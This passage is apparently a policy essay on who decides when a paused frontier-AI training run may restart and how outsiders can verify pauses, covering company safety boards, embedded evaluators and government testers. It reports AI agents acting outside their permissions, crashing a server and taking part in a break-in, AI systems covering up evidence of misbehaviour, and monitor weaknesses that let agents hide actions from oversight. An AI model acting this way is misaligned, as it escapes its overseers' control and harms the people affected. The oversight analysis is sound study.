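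Some restarts would probably never have reached the committee. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and that the company repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face came to light. At the time, this must have looked like routine maintenance. A committee of part-time directors can't approve every repair, so a veto over restarts needs a rule for which ones it covers. A sensible rule would cover any work that stopped because a model acted outside its permissions, however minor the damage seemed. Staff could still misapply the rule. Ten days before the evaluations resumed, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The audit could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier problems.

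### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has a less direct role in the decision. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The number of directors it could elect was designed to grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, eventually reaching a majority of the board. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

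The trustees cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run, forbid it to restart one, or veto the Responsible Scaling Policy. If they thought a restart was unsafe, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Their power to replace a majority of the board gives a chief executive good reason to take them seriously. But finding a new director takes weeks, and engineers can resume a run in an afternoon, so the trust is better placed to punish a reckless restart than to prevent one.

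The directors Anthropic's trust chooses also have more freedom to consider money than OpenAI's do. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. A director who weighed the cost of another month's delay would be following the law. The trustees have no shares, but the directors who would vote on a restart may have some, since companies commonly pay directors partly in stock.

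Members of the trust have more secure seats than members of OpenAI's committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers cannot remove them. But the short terms make it easy for the other trustees to drop a dissenter quietly. Christiano, one of the original five trustees, left in 2024 for a job in the US government. He is one of the few people to have served on both companies' safety bodies.

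Shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement if a large enough supermajority votes for it. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental design, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. A failsafe is reasonable for an untested institution, but this one makes the trust's independence depend on how large the required majority is and who holds the votes. Under an 80 percent requirement, for example, investors with just over a fifth of the votes could block a change. But if a few founders and early investors held nearly all the votes, they could change the trust without anyone else's support.

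The planned stock listing would require the company to file its charter and describe its voting rights, so outsiders could examine the terms. Thousands of small shareholders are also harder to gather into a supermajority than a dozen venture funds, but that helps only if the new shares carry a substantial part of the vote.

A listing also makes lawsuits easier. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, shareholders need 2 percent of the shares to sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. In a listed one, $2 million worth of shares is enough. At a valuation of $500 billion, that lowers the required holding from $10 billion to $2 million. A shareholder worried about safety could sue after a hasty restart, but one who had lost money could sue during a long pause. I suspect there would be more of the second kind. Even without a lawsuit, directors would see investors' reaction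 to a pause in the share price every day.

Anthropic's public description of the trust does not mention a technical staff or a duty to publish its advice. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, it did not say that the trustees had any part in starting or ending the pause.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tried to use its independence on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board belonged to the nonprofit, investors had no vote on it, and its independent members held no shares in the company. On paper, it was close to ideal for making a difficult safety decision.

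The board reinstated Altman within five days. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire them. Many employees had money at risk, because investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, is now on the Safety and Security Committee.

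There was little doubt that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. They lost because employees could leave together and a rich partner was ready to pay them. The board also gave the public almost no reasons for the dismissal, so employees had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A law firm later reviewed the episode and found that the board had acted within its discretion, but had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react to a safety decision, though it is good evidence about a board's power to act alone.

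Poor information had weakened the board long before that week. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board that learns of product launches that way could hardly judge whether a training run was ready to resume.

Refusing a restart would provoke less anger than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees would keep their jobs, their leader and most of their projects, and some would welcome the refusal, judging by the 2026 staff letter about slowing the field. But the committee would have to keep refusing for weeks as a rival caught up and managers asked it to reconsider, whereas a dismissal takes one vote. Staff tired of waiting could leave a few at a time, which may be just as damaging as a mass resignation.

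The board has had stronger legal backing since 2023. OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that its safety committee will keep its authority, and California can take a dispute about those promises to court. Directors who delayed a restart could say they were legally forbidden to consider investors' losses. In 2023, directors had a duty to the mission but no such written commitment to show investors who objected.

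Commercial pressure has also grown. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the new corporation after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans a stock-market listing in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit can still remove the company's directors, but since most people on one board also sit on the other, the majority would often have to vote against themselves. The undertakings make it harder to overrule the committee openly, but they do little about people threatening to quit, the kind of pressure that worked last time.

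### Should the decision stay inside the company?

Speed is a strong argument for an internal body. Directors can hold a call the evening test results arrive, and they can see trade secrets and unpatched security flaws that the company could not safely show to many outsiders. They may also know which manager tends to be optimistic and which team has been understaffed. A pause that ends promptly once the work is safe delays the company less, so a company that expects a prompt decision has less reason to avoid pausing.

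Most boards owe their loyalty to the company, which is the usual objection to letting them decide. This is only partly true of Anthropic's board, and OpenAI's committee has a duty to the mission alone. The harder problem is that the mission can justify either restarting or waiting. A director who believes that a careless rival will win if OpenAI waits can vote for an early restart for humanity's sake, not for profit. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its general promise to pause. Removing the financial motive is worthwhile, but directors can still believe that their own company ought to be in front.

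Private decisions make this worse, because outsiders can't tell a strict committee from a lenient one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of the restarts management proposes are safe. If the committee approves everything, the chance that an approved restart is safe stays at 80 percent. If it approves 95 percent of the safe restarts and half of the unsafe ones, that chance rises to about 88 percent. If it approves 95 percent of the safe ones but only a tenth of the unsafe ones, the chance is about 97 percent. The public therefore needs to know about refusals, but OpenAI's committee keeps them confidential.

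Publishing the decision would help a great deal. In two pages, the members could state which work may resume, what the restart condition was, which results they relied on, how each of them voted and why anyone disagreed. They could leave out details that would help an attacker and say that they had done so. On the day the US Federal Reserve announces an interest-rate decision, it names the officials who voted against it, even though these decisions can move markets worldwide. Even a short published decision about OpenAI's large August run would have shown whether the evidence of alignment the company had asked for was part of the reason for restarting.

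Dissents would be the most informative part of a published decision, because a member who writes that the tests were too few, or that the model seemed to recognise them, gives outside researchers something specific to check. The possibility of a dissent may also improve the majority's decision, because members who expect a colleague to publish an objection have a reason to address it first.

Publishing members' disagreements would have drawbacks. If a restart led to harm, lawyers for the injured would quote the dissent in their complaint. Anticipating this, the company's lawyers might urge members to settle their differences by phone and publish a bland unanimous text. Members might also become less willing to ask naive questions, which are often the useful ones. Publishing the votes and reasons but keeping the discussion private would reduce this problem, though some of the real argument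 would still move to unrecorded conversations.

Publishing a decision also doesn't correct the information behind it. If management shows the committee 3,000 clean trials and leaves out an earlier attempt that failed, the members may publish a decision that is careful and honest but wrong. Their reasons would reassure people more than a press release would, which makes the mistake more dangerous. A duty to publish therefore helps much less if the body lacks its own staff and access to raw results.

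OpenAI could close the largest gap by adding one clause to the contract it has already promised. The clause would bar the company from resuming any run it stopped for safety reasons until the committee approves in writing, and would require the committee to publish its decision within five days. OpenAI could also let the committee hire three or four engineers under the entitlement the nonprofit already has. Anthropic would have to change more, because its trustees have no part in such decisions, but it could require the agreement of most of the directors they elected. At either company, the real test would come when the committee members or directors refused a restart. They would need to have their reasons ready to publish the same day, before staff and investors heard someone else's version.

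## Can outside evaluators tell whether training has stopped?

A committee that can refuse a restart needs to know whether the paused work stopped and whether the company has met its restart condition. These questions usually require separate evidence. A log may show that a training run ended on 20 September, but not that the model is safe to train further. A model may also pass every test even though the company secretly trained it throughout the pause.

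### Evidence that the work has stopped

Training a large model leaves several kinds of record. None is enough alone, because each can miss something different.

| Evidence | What an investigator can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler records | Which jobs ran on which chips, who started them and when they ended | Paused work that someone relabelled as testing or product work |
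| Accounts of computing use | Whether every chip-hour has an explanation | Chips missing from the inventory, and runs smaller than the margin of error |
| Cloud providers' invoices | How much computing the company rented | Computers that a partner or subsidiary rented |
| Saved copies of the model | Whether that model changed during the pause | Training of a different model, or copies that someone deleted |
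| Power use | Whether a site was busy | What its chips were doing |
| Staff interviews | What the job names mean and what people worked on | Work that the interviewees didn't know about or wouldn't discuss |

The accounts of computing use are the best check on relabelled work, but they need to be precise. Suppose a company controls 400,000 chips and announces a two-week halt. The chips provide 134.4 million chip-hours over the two weeks. If recorded jobs, repairs and idle time account for 98 percent of those hours, the remaining 2 percent could run 8,000 chips for the whole halt. That is probably too few chips for the company's largest training run, but plenty for a serious experiment.

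Rented computers are harder to check because they may not be on the company's inventory. The cloud provider keeps its own records, which the company can't edit. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so the provider may have a financial interest in what those records show.

Power use helps outside evaluators mainly when it falls. If power use at a site that normally trains models stays very low for two weeks, training there has almost certainly stopped. If it stays high, the company may be violating the pause, or it may have switched the chips to customer use. Reinforcement learning (RL) is especially hard to distinguish from customer use because much of the computing in an RL run goes into running the model on tasks, as it does when customers use the model.

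Saved copies can also show which version of a model the company resumed training from. After OpenAI's July incident, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had continued training the same model from where it left off instead of returning to a copy saved before the misbehaviour. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's direct competitor Anthropic, passed on the claim, said he had no inside knowledge, and urged OpenAI to explain what it had done. His request was reasonable, even coming from a competitor. An evaluator with access to the saved copies and their dates could determine where training resumed without revealing how the model works.

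Interviews are more reliable for questions about events than for questions that require estimates. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party should survey or interview employees and managers instead. Both were discussing how much AI speeds up research, which people have to estimate. Someone checking a pause can ask about events, such as whether an engineer's run stopped on the 20th and what the engineer did the next day, and compare the answers with the logs.

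None of these records would show progress that needs little computing. During a halt, researchers can read old results, write code and design a better training method, then use it as soon as training resumes. Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress suggests that such work matters a great deal. Doing this work isn't cheating if the company promised only to stop training, but outsiders shouldn't assume that a halt in training stops progress.

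The records also need protection. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI activity as critical to security. An evaluator would rely on some of the same tools to check a pause. Copying the logs each day to storage that neither staff nor AI agents can alter would make them much better evidence.

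### Embedded evaluators

Investigators who arrive after a company announces a pause will usually be too late to help with the restart. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators who already work inside the company know the systems and the staff, so they could start checking on the first day.

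This is part of the case for embedded evaluators. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei wanted them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this access the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. Anthropic made the commitment without waiting for its competitors, and in November Amodei proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation.

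Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. US regulators permanently assign examiners to the largest banks, where they see internal records and talk to staff. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power. Bank examiners have a legal right to the bank's records, and their agencies can restrict its business. An embedded AI evaluator can't force the company to do anything, but it can tell the public more than bank examiners, who generally can't publish what they find.

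Even supervisors with legal powers can fail to get problems fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that the Fed's supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Placing evaluators inside an AI company helps detect training that continues during a pause, but somebody still has to act on what they find.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to employees. This access covers much of what an investigator would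 want when checking a pause, but Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Next, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The METR team has six members. A Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), described their access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company equipment and a place to work.

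Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If the restart test for a pause were repeatable, a second evaluator could run it again and see whether the first had made a mistake.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information. In a joint exercise METR ran with several developers earlier in the year, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies also approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

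Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly, and this includes some of the best evidence that training has stopped. The public would have to accept the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the logs, which is reasonable if the company can't remove the conclusion. A statement such as "The run stopped on 20 September and had not resumed by 30 September" reveals almost nothing to a rival. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance on a few such statements that the evaluator may always publish, including one that training has resumed.

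### What outside access found in 2026

METR's autumn work at Anthropic is a good test of how much an evaluator can learn with access to a company. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic's summer pause was over by the end of August, so they may have been there for part of it. METR was measuring the pace of research, but its access included some of the data it would have needed to confirm when the pause began and ended.

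METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Using Anthropic's own capabilities index, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

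If Anthropic had promised to stay paused until progress fell below twice the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether progress had fallen that far. Two and a half people with unusually good access for eleven weeks could not resolve the uncertainty. A condition that evaluators can measure precisely would help more than additional access.

Readers also saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, to say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important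 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

These rights are valuable because they at least let readers see how much of the argument they must take on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts who saw it might well have disagreed with METR about acceleration. The rights would matter less for a simple conclusion about whether a run had stopped, because experts would have less to disagree about in a log with no training jobs.

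METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

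The public sentence was defensible, but it understated how close Anthropic was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company could likewise describe a pause in a statement that is literally true but misleading, and only someone who could also read the private version would notice.

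Outsiders could still use METR's findings. Anthropic's published threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) applied that wording to METR's public report and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Written conditions let people judge from partial evidence without waiting for the company to announce its answer.

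On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI's restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in one of the company's safeguards, the system that monitors its internal AI agents. One employee from each evaluator had spent three weeks testing the system. Reuters reported that some agents could have used one of the weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

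METR and Redwood found the weaknesses in a pilot earlier in the year, not three weeks after training resumed, so the date makes the restart look worse than it may have been. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may have been right, but the public had only the company's word. If a restart depends on fixes, the people who found the weaknesses should test the fixes before work resumes. Retesting takes less time than the original search because they already know where to look.

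METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing monitoring and security systems and also found new weaknesses. At both companies, one or two outsiders found problems in a few weeks that the company's own engineers had missed. This is a strong argument for having outsiders test safeguards before every major restart.

### Employees as a second source

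An evaluator who has been misled about which computers exist may never find a hidden training run, but the employees who operate it can tell the evaluator, a regulator or a journalist. If each person who knows about the run has a 2 percent chance of reporting it during the pause, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18 percent for 10 people, 64 percent for 50 and 98 percent for 200.

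Employees who know about a hidden training run don't decide independently whether to report it. They hold shares in the same company, have signed similar confidentiality agreements and may all believe their company ought to win. If one stays quiet for those reasons, the others probably will too. A company can also divide the work so that few people understand what a run is for. As AI agents do more of the research, a hidden run may need fewer people, which would make employee reports less likely to reveal it.

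Publishing the exact scope of a pause would help employees detect violations. An engineer who sees a large job running may assume that the pause doesn't cover it. With a list of paused runs, the engineer can check the job against the list and ask a colleague about any discrepancy. Embedded evaluators also help, because answering a question from an evaluator in the same office takes less courage than calling a reporter. The evaluator can then check the answer against the logs, which protects the company from mistaken or malicious reports.

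Legal protection for employees who report a false pause depends on their job and whom they tell. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations, but an engineer who schedules training jobs may not be in that group. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, so the engineer would be safer reporting a false public statement about a pause to the attorney general than to a newspaper.

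Employees can also have financial reasons to stay silent. In 2024, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry. A company that wants outsiders to believe its pauses are real could promise in writing that no agreement prevents current or former staff from saying whether paused work has resumed.

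Public resignations draw attention to a problem, but usually give outsiders little to check. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led the company's work on aligning much more capable AI, so his criticism was worth taking seriously. But outsiders can't tell from a judgement about culture whether a particular training run stopped on a particular day. Resigning also ends the employee's access, so a worried engineer may do more good by staying and talking to an evaluator.

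### When faster detection makes companies wait

Better detection can sometimes discourage companies from stopping, an effect Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied with a mathematical model in *Racing to Ruin*. The paper begins with remarks made in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

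The model has two identical firms. Each improves its technology at a steady speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Progress also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both firms stop.

A firm weighs the percentage gain in profits from a little more progress against the chance of disaster. Early in the race, the gain is larger than the risk. Eventually the gain falls to the level of the risk, even for a firm that assumes its rival will advance no further. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

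Fudenberg and Koh then delay the news. After a firm stops, its rival learns of it at a random time, with an average delay of 1/*ω*. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls behind while the risk of disaster continues. If news is too slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, which means that neither firm could do better by changing its own plan. In their simplest example, this happens when *ω* is below

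*rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*).

Here *r* is how heavily firms discount future profits, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *λ* is the risk of disaster. With the paper's illustrative values (*r* = 0.1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and *λ* = 1), the threshold is 1/15, so racing forever is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If news arrives fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would still rather stop second.

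When firms also fear that a rival might never stop, whatever happens, faster news of whether it has stopped can, surprisingly, make a pause harder. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on a date they both expect. Faster news helps a firm that goes first, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it makes an expected date harder to keep. Each firm is tempted to continue until it sees that the other has really stopped, and faster news means it loses less by waiting, but neither stops if both wait.

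With the same values, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 units, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, the firms always race. If it is shorter, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Improving detection from slow to moderately fast therefore makes things worse, but improving it further makes them better.

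These numbers shouldn't guide policy directly. Firms in the example might stop despite trusting each other so little because a disaster risk of 1 means about a 63 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time if they keep racing. The paper's more useful lesson is that companies planning to stop on the same date need a reason not to wait for each other, such as a penalty for any company that misses the date.

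The model also leaves out much of what makes real pauses hard to verify. It assumes that news of a stop is always true, so its firms can't fake one. They also can't restart, although real companies can. Being able to restart should make stopping first less risky, since a company can resume if nobody follows. But it also means that news of a stop can go out of date, as it did in October, when OpenAI took 22 days to announce its restart. Evaluators would need to report restarts as quickly as stops.

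Clark concluded from the paper that any slowdown would need both shared information and tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control does. That seems right, but the tools would also need to work quickly, because a yearly audit would be little use to a company deciding this week whether to follow a rival's pause.

### Can evaluators afford to accuse their host?

Outside evaluators have access to a company's systems only because the company allows it. An evaluator that accuses the company of faking a pause may lose that access, and with it the ability to catch later problems. The evaluator might therefore soften its findings without being asked.

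Financial ties can make this worse. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it said pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, include financial and operational independence from the company under evaluation. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its consultants' reliance on an Anthropic product is hard to reconcile with that standard.

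METR is in a stronger position because it took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment and, by August, had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It did accept free tokens for Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data, and it has received access and tokens from other developers too. A funder could replace the tokens fairly easily, but only Anthropic can provide access to its internal records.

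METR has so far criticised Anthropic without losing access to the company. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then gave METR's staff access for eleven weeks, and later gave six of them employee-like access. This is encouraging, but criticising a company's argument is much less damaging than accusing the company of lying about a pause. No evaluator has publicly made such an accusation, so nobody knows how a company would respond.

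Evaluators also depend on the company to answer honestly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what had been removed. METR's reviewers still had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and they acknowledged that their methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access should reduce this problem because evaluators can look things up instead of asking, but it won't eliminate the problem if the company controls which systems evaluators know about.

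The company also has legitimate reasons to limit access, since each additional person with access to training records makes a leak more likely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive records on the company's own machines and taking away only their conclusions.

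A fixed contract would make it harder for the company to punish an evaluator. The company could guarantee access for two years, allow removal only for a breach of confidentiality, and let an outside arbitrator decide any dispute. The evaluator could also publish a list of the records it asked for and didn't receive, without describing their contents. If the company refused to show its invoices for rented computers during a pause, readers would know to worry about that gap.

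Regular public statements from the evaluator would help even if the company ended its contract. During a pause, the evaluator could publish the same short statement every Monday, saying that it had checked the records and found no sign that the paused work had resumed. If the company removed the evaluator, it could stop the next statement, but readers would notice its absence.

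## Should government testers have to approve a restart?

Outside evaluators work inside an AI company by invitation, and they can report a restart but can't prevent one. A government could give its own testers a legal right of entry and the power to refuse a restart. Several governments already test advanced models, and in June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. But nearly all of this government testing and intervention concerned models ready for customers.

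Testing before release mostly checks what customers could do with a finished model. To approve a restart, testers would have to judge an unfinished model that further training will change, and whether it could escape from the computers it runs on. Testers who are good at checking finished models may have little practice judging a training run and no right to see one.

### What testers can do now

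The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements provided access to major new models before and after release, but did not make the testing transparent to the public or include every frontier developer, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. CAISI can advise a company not to restart, but NIST is not a regulator, so the company can ignore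 the advice.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on cooperation. The British government set it up in 2023 inside a ministry, without statutory powers of its own. Anthropic's summer pause followed an incident in one of the institute's tests, but Anthropic did not say that the institute had approved the restart.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and it can test the model or appoint experts to test it. If the model poses a serious risk, the European Commission, which includes the office, can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which can be well before training ends. But they don't have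 to wait for a reply, and the power to order a withdrawal is of little use if the company has never put the model on the market.

Neither the US agreements nor the EU's powers require a company to get a tester's permission before it resumes training. The US agreements give testers access but no right of approval, and the EU's powers let officials step in after a company has acted.

### The June order

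President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", meaning its hacking ability passed a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide. The developer could then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

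The order cannot serve as a basis for requiring government approval of a restart. It does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, and development includes training. Congress could still create such a requirement, because the clause limits only what officials may do under that section of the order.

Being able to ask about an unfinished model could still be useful during a pause. If a company had stopped a run because it suspected the model had dangerous hacking ability, it could get a second opinion from the NSA. That opinion would help the company decide what safeguards the model needed, but the public couldn't use it to check whether those safeguards were in place.

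OpenAI agreed to take part within days. According to Quartz (2026), George Osborne, who leads its work with national governments, said democratic governments had "a big role to play in how this technology is used and deployed". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary review can miss risks if major developers decline to join, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

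### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI first went through government review before the framework was ready. Two White House offices, citing security, asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI said the next day that customers would need government clearance, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the initial group had 20 partners and that Sam Altman told employees officials were approving access "customer by customer".

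By 7 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials. If the changes mattered, officials improved a frontier model's release in about two weeks, which is encouraging. A published list of the changes would let outsiders judge whether they mattered.

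Also on 7 July, OpenAI resumed the internal hacking evaluations it had briefly interrupted. Officials had spent two weeks considering who could use GPT-5.6, but under the June order they had no say over when OpenAI could resume the tests. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing of this kind, so a government can review a model's release carefully and still have no part in the riskier decision to resume testing.

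OpenAI also may not have been entirely free to refuse the request. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* noted that the request came two weeks after the government's directive to Anthropic, and that cooperation in this period "doesn't seem all that voluntary". A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models has a strong reason to agree.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

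The Commerce Department's 12 June directive to Anthropic relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive American technology. It suspended foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed this, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) also reported that the directive forced the suspension. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem the company considered narrow. It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

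Export controls are poorly suited to stopping a training run. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why some Anthropic employees lost access. But American staff who train a model on American computers and share it with nobody export nothing. A similar directive during a pause might therefore remove half a research team but let the rest restart the run.

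The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks and agreeing to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

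This is the closest the US government came in 2026 to approving the end of a stop. The government decided when the models could return, and anyone with an account could see whether Anthropic was complying. But the condition quoted in the letter has no pass mark, named tester or test result. OpenAI's restart conditions had the same weakness, so letting a government decide doesn't by itself make the condition checkable.

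In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Friday order met few of those requirements because it came without an explanation.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's principles

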